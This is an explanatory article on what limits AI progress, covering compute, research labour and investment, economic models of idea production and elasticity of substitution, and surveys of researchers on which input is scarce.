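# Resource limits on AI progress: engineers, investment and compute

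## What a research field needs and what it means for one input to limit it

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on four inputs: skilled people, computing power, data, and the money that pays for them. Companies and universities use these inputs first in research, which produces new methods and models, and then in deployment, which makes finished models available to users. All four are limited, and economists and AI researchers study them to estimate how fast AI can improve and which shortage would slow it most.

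The people in AI research are researchers, who think up methods and judge results, and engineers, who write the code and keep large numbers of chips working together. Many do both jobs. Compute is the computing power used for AI, measured in arithmetic operations, money or chips. Because chips differ, a common unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Data includes the text, images and practice problems used to train a model, such as the program behind a chatbot.

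Money helps a laboratory only when it is spent on one of the other three inputs. If a company wants twice as many chips and the factories have no more to sell this year, extra money only determines which buyer gets the available chips and at what price. Much of the spending is capital expenditure, meaning the purchase of long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power plants, so companies pay well before they see returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat money as part of a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, revenue buys more chips and data, and those improve the next models. They also note that most of what AI laboratories spend comes from investors acting on their expectations, rather than from current revenue. Funding can therefore grow faster than the technology improves, or run out while the technology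 is still improving.

### Three uses of compute

Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. Experimental compute goes into everything researchers try before or apart from that run, including small trial models, comparisons between two methods, and ideas that fail. Inference compute runs a finished model for customers or the laboratory's own staff.

Final training runs get most of the public attention, but they took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went to training that never directly shaped a public product. Inference for research has since grown quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the share itself, which must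 have started at 1% or less to rise that much and may still be small.

Research and deployment use the same hardware, and a chip serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. A chip shortage may slow research, or it may lead to higher prices and tighter usage limits for customers, depending on how a company divides its chips.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Two laboratories with equal hardware can end up with very different models because one uses better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain test score and a new method needs 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. The laboratory can now reach the same score with a quarter of the compute, or use all 100 units to train a model that would have needed 400 with the old method.

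Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the laboratory in the example also doubles its hardware to 200 units, its effective compute is 200 × 4 = 800, eight times the starting point.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the real rate from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14), which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Growth in compute itself contributed even more to performance over the same period. As a simple cross-check, Cunningham and colleagues report that matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019, a halving about every nine months. Other estimates they collect, which cover all stages of training rather than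 just the first, range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. This range is unlikely to narrow soon, because data on training compute since 2024 are scarce.

The multiplication also hides the fact that some algorithmic gains depend on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) divided the efficiency gains of 2017 to 2023 among separate inventions and found that two of them accounted for 88% of the total, on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. Both improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the gain credited to better algorithms comes from using more compute.

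Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is efficiency and *T* is training compute. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further to 20 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute. They do not claim that the world works this way. Researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing, and might have found other methods if it had not been.

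### When one input holds back the rest

If ten researchers share one machine, and each can plan and analyse one experiment a week that takes the machine a day, the team plans ten experiments a week but can run only seven. An eleventh researcher would only lengthen the queue. A second machine raises the weekly count to ten rather than fourteen, because the researchers can plan and analyse only ten, and a third machine would go unused. If the team then hires six more researchers, it can plan sixteen experiments a week but its two machines can run only fourteen, so machines are the limit again.

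The binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed progress most, while more of the others would add little. It can change over time. At first, the team was limited by compute. After it bought more machines, it was limited by staff, and after it hired more people, it was limited by compute again. Each time, progress sped up by less than the number of new machines or staff would suggest.

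Real laboratories are more flexible than this. When the machine is full, researchers can run smaller tests or choose their seven experiments more carefully. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, so adding more of one helps little without more of the other. If it is above 1, they are substitutes. Its value for researchers and compute is one of the main disputes in the field.

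The bottleneck can also be part of the research itself rather than something a company buys. Suppose a training process has two necessary stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI tools cut one stage's use to a tenth but leave the other unchanged. The total falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if the first stage needed no compute at all, the gain would only be twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI-assisted research to produce "growth spurts" of this sort, in which progress on the easy part is fast until the untouched part accounts for nearly all the resources used.

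### Measuring progress

Judging which input would speed progress most requires a measure of progress. Single benchmarks, or standard tests, work poorly over long periods because they no longer separate good models once all of them score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Epoch AI works out which tests are harder by using models that took several of them.

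The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and predicts the score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how much the expected score changes as capability rises. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

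Those anchors are a convention, and so is the spacing between points. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the intervals. A ten-point gain at the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain lower down. The index is still useful for comparing rates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and used the company's own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so METR looked for another cause and attributed most of the acceleration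 to AI's help with the research.

METR's own measure, the time horizon, uses human working time as its unit. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then fits a curve to a model's results to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and that models usually finish much faster. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

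It is easy to read too much into a time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR also ran out of suitable long tasks, and by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), uses a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

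### Limits on levels and limits on growth

A limit can cap either the amount of something or how fast it grows. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the chip's output, however many engineers work on it. The world's stock of AI chips, by contrast, has no obvious ceiling, but it can grow only so fast because factories and power plants have long lead times (the time between ordering something and being able to use it).

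The difference matters because measured capability follows the logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues find a slope of about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute. If efficiency triples every year and affects the score as compute does, the yearly gain in ECI points is roughly as follows.

| Growth of training compute | Points from compute | Points from efficiency | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
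| Fourfold a year | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Twofold a year | 4.5 | 7 | 11.5 |
| None | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If compute grows more slowly, progress slows but does not stop. Steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying, and a laboratory that stops adding compute loses more than half of its yearly gain, even if its existing stock is enormous.

The bottom row is probably too optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that efficiency tripled each year while the research effort behind it, including both people and experimental compute, also tripled. This implies an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent, of about 1. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has also required ever more research. With a fixed number of staff and machines, improvement should therefore slow unless better AI makes up the difference.

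Forecasters have predicted a limit to compute growth too early in the past. In the early 2020s CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the compute of a noteworthy 2012 model, which is a little over fivefold growth a year. CSET judged it almost certain that this pace could not last, because of the cost, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. It advised governments to give more priority to training and keeping researchers. Yet a June 2024 estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, put average growth since 2010 at four to five times a year, so any slowdown by then was either small or recent.

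### Subfields and transfer

AI is a collection of subfields, which the discussion so far has treated as one. They include computer vision, robotics, language and protein structure prediction, and each has its own problems, data and specialists. Transfer means that progress in one subfield causes progress in another. It affects how much progress a given budget can produce. If better language models also make better robot controllers, a frontier laboratory (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day) can put most of its people and chips into one general model and improve many subfields at once. Without transfer, every subfield needs its own engineers, data and experiments, and giving more to one may leave less for the others.

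Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor. The new model also beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots, and it improved on robot tasks it had not been explicitly trained on. This looks like transfer, but the same release also brought better coding, reasoning and vision, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

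However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and where laboratories had focused their training. METR's November 2026 tests included work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful.

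## How researchers and computing power combine to produce new methods

In economics, a production function is a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. In AI research, the inputs are research labour and experimental compute, and the output is better methods. A laboratory that can't get more chips could use a good production function to estimate how much hiring could help. It also matters for forecasts in which AI systems do the research, because labour would then become plentiful long before chips did.

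### The Jones model

Most work on the question starts from a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

where *A* is the level of a technology (here, algorithmic efficiency), *I* is research effort, and θ is a constant.

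The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually expect a smaller gain, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others, an effect they call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, and having ten times as many multiplies it by about five.

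The exponent β describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If β is above zero, every advance makes the next one harder. With β at 0.5, a fourfold rise in *A* halves the growth rate unless research effort rises too.

The best-known evidence that β is above zero is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper studied a range of industries, products and firms, and found in all of them that research effort was rising while progress per researcher fell. For example, Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

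Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over four decades, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, even though ideas in chip design became much harder to find. This ratio is the "return to research effort", or *r*, which equals λ/β when effort and technology both grow steadily.

*r* = 1 is an important threshold in the debate over a "software intelligence explosion", a scenario in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without new hardware. Suppose AI systems did all the research, and each doubling of efficiency let the same chips run twice as many of them. Research effort would then double whenever *A* doubled, and each doubling would multiply the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Each doubling would therefore come sooner than the last if λ is larger than β, so that *r* is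 above 1, and later if *r* is below 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for three subfields of AI, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, while the ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) run from well below 1 to above 2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the averages into the Jones formula and calculates that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else ran short.

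That calculation uses a λ of 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If researchers duplicated each other's work, doubling their number would less than double the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such high values unrealistic, and hope that the ratio λ/β is more trustworthy than either exponent. But how fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between the exponents as well as their ratio. With λ at 0.7 and the same *r*, the calculation gives a little over two and a half years rather than one and a half.

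The measurements behind these exponents are poor. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer relies on "residual connections", shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers of a network, and these owe a lot to work in computer vision. A more basic problem, according to Erdil and colleagues, is that for many technologies no available measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Nobody believes that assumption, so the data must be too weak to show how large the effect is.

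The formula also has no hard limit on parallel work. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but with infinitely many researchers it predicts infinite progress immediately. In reality, they would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some inventions have to come before others. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much any amount of effort can achieve at once. Ho and Whitfill think this version deals with the problem, but it is harder to estimate.

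### Adding compute

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by money spent, which pays for equipment as well as people. Combining the two causes little error while both grow together, as they have in AI, but it doesn't show what happens when labour grows and compute does not.

To study that case, economists replace the single quantity *I* with a function of experimental compute *K* and research labour *L*. The usual choice is the constant-elasticity formula:

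*F*(*K*, *L*) = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

Take a laboratory with equal weights (γ = 0.5), and set its compute, labour and research effort all to 1. Now multiply labour by ten and leave compute alone. With σ at 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and the formula becomes

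*F* = 1 / (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8.

Ten times the labour produces 1.8 times the research effort. With unlimited labour, the second term would shrink to zero and *F* would reach only 1/0.5 = 2. The table gives results for other values of σ and for larger increases in labour.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
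| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | none |

Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling, but it can be very high. A σ of 0.83 is hard to distinguish from 1 when labour rises tenfold. The penalty for parallel work reduces these figures further. With λ at 0.7, the 1.8-fold rise in effort speeds up progress only about 1.5-fold.

Compute also changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can substitute for compute and the threshold is still *r* = 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits its ceiling, and progress eventually slows as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1) there is no ceiling, but *r* has to be multiplied by labour's share. Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's spending to put compute's share at about two-thirds, which leaves a third for labour and reduces their range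 for *r* from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

They also tried a second method that doesn't use paper counts. From late 2022, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. Weighting the two inputs by their cost gives an *r* of just under 1, close to Cunningham and colleagues' value of about 1. Reducing *r* to a third of that leaves it far below the threshold.

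Even these lower estimates of *r* may be too high. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the gains credited to better methods may have depended on growing compute, in which case *r* would be lower with compute fixed than the historical record suggests. Other omissions make the estimates too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and they account for increases in the number of researchers but not in their quality.

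### What four laboratories' spending implies about σ

Economists can estimate σ from the way firms respond to prices. If the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, a firm that minimizes the cost of its research will buy more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more. If σ is 0.5, it buys 1.4 times as much, and its compute bill per employee falls. If σ is 1, it buys twice as much and the bill stays the same. If σ is 2.58, it buys six times as much and the bill triples.

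*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this reasoning to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, between 2014 and 2024. They fitted a line relating the logarithm of experimental compute per employee to the logarithm of the ratio of wages to compute prices, allowing each firm its own starting level. The slope of the line, σ, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. On this estimate, researchers and compute are good substitutes, and a laboratory with abundant labour could manage with little new hardware.

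In their second version, Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of operations. A new method that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, so perhaps researchers need tests near the size of the latest models. The second version therefore uses the number of near-frontier experiments that the experimental compute could support, which is proportional to experimental compute divided by training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

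The same spending history supports both answers, depending on whether price is measured per unit of compute or per experiment. Between 2014 and 2024, the price of a unit of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and the laboratories bought so much more of it that compute took a larger share of their spending. By this measure, they were using compute to replace other things, because its share rose as it got cheaper. But training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By this second measure, the laboratories probably can't do without compute, because they spent a larger share on it even as it got more expensive.

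Whitfill and Wu offer one way to test the two versions against each other. If the first were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. This counts against the first version but doesn't prove the second, because adding a control can also make a flawed model worse.

The data are also weak, especially for experimental compute, which laboratories rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu found one press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every firm in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant over time, the estimates would be unaffected, because the firms' starting levels would absorb the error. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable to this error,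 because using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which partly guarantees the second version's very close fit of 98% of the variation.

A ratio of one unit of other research to three units of final training looks doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024. Josh You's estimate that final training runs used 10% of its R&D compute implies nine units of other research for every unit of final training. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, since OpenAI may count as "training" many runs that never led to a product, which this debate needs to count as experiments.

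The other inputs also involve guesswork. Headcounts include sales and operations staff. Reliable wage data exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, so the remaining wages are estimated from job advertisements and salary websites. The model also assumes that all workers are equally good and that each laboratory chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute. The second assumption is doubtful for companies that were growing this quickly.

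Whitfill and Wu reran the analysis several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The near-zero estimate holds up fairly well, but the estimate of 2.58 is less robust. With data from 2020 onwards it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and a different way of calculating compute prices brings it down to 0.89. A value below 1 implies a ceiling, although with equal weights that ceiling would be more than 300 times the current level of effort. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

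### Arguments that compute is not a hard limit

Researchers at Epoch AI borrowed a figure from American manufacturing, a very different industry, where one study put the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 0.7. If σ is similar for labour and computing power in AI research, and the two inputs have equal weight, unlimited labour could make software progress only five or six times as fast.

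Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presented as a rough research note. He reports that estimates from across the economy imply ceilings of 2 to 100 times the current pace, and argues that AI research should be at the high end or above it.

Some of Davidson's objections concern the economic evidence. Most studies cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, but the disputed scenario involves changes of many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over that range. The studies also look mostly at the short run. A factory that suddenly gets more workers has few ways to use them, but over years its managers can redesign production, and long-run estimates of σ are closer to 1. Davidson expects that AI researchers who think quickly could reorganise their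 work in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, because a laboratory also needs experiments to test a new way of doing research.

Another objection is that the economic studies measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. If that is roughly right, studies that only count workers miss much of what labour can contribute. However, eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence.

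Davidson also finds the implied ceilings hard to believe. Trillions of extremely capable researchers could stop unpromising experiments early, speed up every piece of code and design much better tests, so he considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible. He therefore expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1. This is a judgment about what ideal researchers could do with today's machines, and he accepts that a sceptic could disagree.

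Some evidence suggests that designing better experiments is difficult, at least for AI systems. *MLS-Bench* (2026) includes a test of five AI agents on problems in language-model training. The agents normally got three full training runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In the test, they could divide the compute of the first two runs among experiments of any size. This only added to their options, but they generally did worse. The agents date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may have better judgment, but these lacked the skill to substitute better experiment design for compute.

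Davidson's argument about experiments is probably the most important. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given kind. During a software intelligence explosion, a laboratory could therefore run ever more experiments on the same chips, and no essential input would stay fixed. The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model provides the natural counterargument. In that version, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the frontier model and the experiment in equal proportion, so if the laboratory uses the saved compute for a more capable model, the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't rise.

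Davidson argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against the strictest form of the compute bottleneck, but it relies on a worldwide total. Progress at the frontier depends mainly on a few leading laboratories, and one whose budget grew as fast as its models could have kept its own number of large experiments steady.

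He concluded that there was a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. He also thought a σ between 0.83 and 1 would make little difference in the early stages, when research labour is 10 to 1,000 times its human level. The table above supports that for a tenfold increase but not for a thousandfold one, where research effort rises 32 times with σ at 1 and only 10 times with σ at 0.83.

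### How large experiments need to be

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what works in large models from small ones. Sometimes they can, as with the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which Chan and colleagues cite as an example of extrapolation from smaller runs.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute was used to develop 36 innovations in the first stage of training that were used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed on eight H100 chips, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2. Barnett concluded that a cap on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

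Counting innovations gives a small adjustment the same weight as a major breakthrough. A University of Chicago team reviewed past inventions and ran its own small-scale tests. Its paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), reports that the inventions with the greatest effect tended to be those whose benefits depend on large amounts of compute. All of those the team examined changed attention, the part of a transformer that relates the words in a text to one another. A member of the team argues in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances also needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which would make a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve.

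However, researchers do not always need a large model to discover a method that mainly benefits large models. The evidence that large gains from new methods depend on scale is stronger than the evidence that discovering those methods does.

Barnett also found that, among innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Experiments therefore did get larger, which the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model ignores. The second version assumes that experiments grow in proportion to the compute budgets of notable models, but those budgets grew faster, by about 4.1-fold a year according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Over five years, experiments would grow 32-fold and budgets more than 1,100-fold. If both trends are accurate, the actual growth of experiments lies between what the two versions assume, and σ probably lies between their estimates.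 The comparison is rough, because it covers only methods that reached two particular models, and laboratories with more compute may have kept their most expensive discoveries secret.

Theorists have not resolved the matter either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models automated research but counts only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. It notes that experimental compute could strongly complement labour, and leaves this to future work.

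### Experiments that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and historical data, and that the next step is to run experiments. Their most direct proposal is to randomly assign researchers compute budgets of different sizes and compare how much they discover. Random assignment would remove a problem with all the historical data, which is that the laboratories with the most compute also had the most staff and were working when the field was most advanced.

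Ho and Whitfill would also take methods that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If most of the gains persist at larger scales, laboratories can rely on small experiments, and compute is less of a bottleneck. In other experiments, they would vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI systems might learn to produce better data themselves.

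The argument over how researchers and computing power combine to produce new methods will probably continue. Checking whether a method works at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which almost no one outside the largest companies can afford. Results from a well-run experiment can also be used in a badly chosen model.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both research labour and compute. Since that is expensive, they also propose using AI labour in place of people. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

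The survey would be easy to run but might not reveal much about σ. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 47% if it is 2.58. Few managers could tell these increases apart. A tenfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6 respectively, so a useful experiment needs large differences between teams.

With AI agents, researchers can afford to test such differences. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment in which an agent spends a fixed budget on generating data, training candidate models and evaluating them. The agent can check its balance at any time, and any training run in progress stops when the money runs out. Researchers can repeat the same problem with a budget ten or a hundred times as large and see how the results change. To estimate σ, they would also have to vary the amount of research labour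 separately, and the estimate would apply mainly to agents working on small models.

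## Which input is scarce, according to researchers and company budgets

No one has yet run large experiments on how researchers and compute combine, so the most direct evidence on which input is scarce comes from asking researchers and reading company accounts. The answers seem to conflict. In a 2022 survey, American researchers were more concerned about staff than computers. In 2023, a larger group said cheaper computing had contributed most to progress, and in 2024 employees of leading laboratories talked mainly about waiting for experiments to finish.

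### Two surveys from 2022 and 2023

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that CSET carried out in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. CSET listed about 31,000 people in the United States who had published in leading AI journals and conferences or worked in industry as AI engineers. Of these, 533 answered at least part of the questionnaire, and two-thirds of those who finished it worked in universities.

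Respondents thought of the project that had contributed most to their field and rated what had made it succeed. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These ratings don't measure scarcity, because a project can depend completely on talent the team already has.

If the budget of their current or latest project doubled, 52% of respondents would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data. Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. A shortage of compute more often led them to change a project than to drop it. In the previous two years, 76% had revised projects at least sometimes because they lacked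 compute, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

Answers to the budget question may understate how useful more compute would have been. Among the academics, 82% used machines on their own premises, and 46% used nothing else. A researcher whose university pays for the machines has less reason to spend a grant on them.

Heavy users of compute were the exception. The more hours of chip time respondents had used on their largest project, the more they worried about getting enough in future, and academics at the top of the range worried most. Heavy users also chose compute as their first budget priority more often, according to CSET's 2023 report on the survey. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was holding back work on large general-purpose models but believe this affected only a small minority of researchers.

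In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers from across the field who had published at six leading venues. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), usually called the AI Impacts survey after the research group. They asked participants to estimate how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if only half as much of one of five inputs had been available. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on larger and more available datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

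Participants thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. Data and funding fell in between. However, estimates for each input varied widely, and the differences between inputs were modest. Grace and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

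They also doubted that everyone had understood the question, because far more people than they expected answered 0% or 100%. The question is hard to interpret. Suppose the price of compute halved four times over the decade, falling to a sixteenth of its starting level. Half of that decline could mean two halvings, which would leave the price at a quarter of its starting level, or half the fall in dollars, which would leave it at just over half. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for researchers and researchers develop algorithms.

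Discussing its own survey of how AI affects people's work, METR (2026) warned that people are often bad at estimating what would have happened in other circumstances. Participants in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points.

Even accurate answers to the AI Impacts question would not identify the binding constraint. In the earlier example, ten researchers can plan ten experiments a week but share a machine that can run only seven. Halving the staff would reduce the number run each week from seven to five, and halving the machine's capacity would reduce it to three and a half. Both losses are large, but only more machine time would increase the number of experiments run.

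The two surveys conflict less than their headline results suggest. CSET also asked respondents what had driven AI progress over the past decade, and 59% strongly agreed that more compute had, the highest figure for any of five factors. Only 32% strongly agreed that more researchers had. So although the respondents mostly wanted to hire for their own projects, they ranked compute first for the field as a whole, as the AI Impacts participants did a year later. For the next decade, though, only 40% strongly agreed that compute would drive progress, and better algorithms ranked first with 53%.

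### Interviews with laboratory researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described an imaginary company in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, giving the company 900 times its former research labour. Its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate, and it would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

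Most of the five said that the running time of experiments would then be the main limit. Their guesses for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast. One expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, while another expected 60 years of progress to take three. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights and no penalty for parallel work, a 2- to 20-fold gain from 900 times the labour corresponds to a σ between about 0.5 and 0.9.

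The interviewers asked what would be scarce if labour were not, so the answers were unsurprisingly about compute. These answers help predict what would limit a laboratory after it automated its research, but they are weak evidence about what limited laboratories in 2024. Only one interviewee clearly addressed the limits at that time, saying that compute was already the bottleneck because there was a backlog of experiments.

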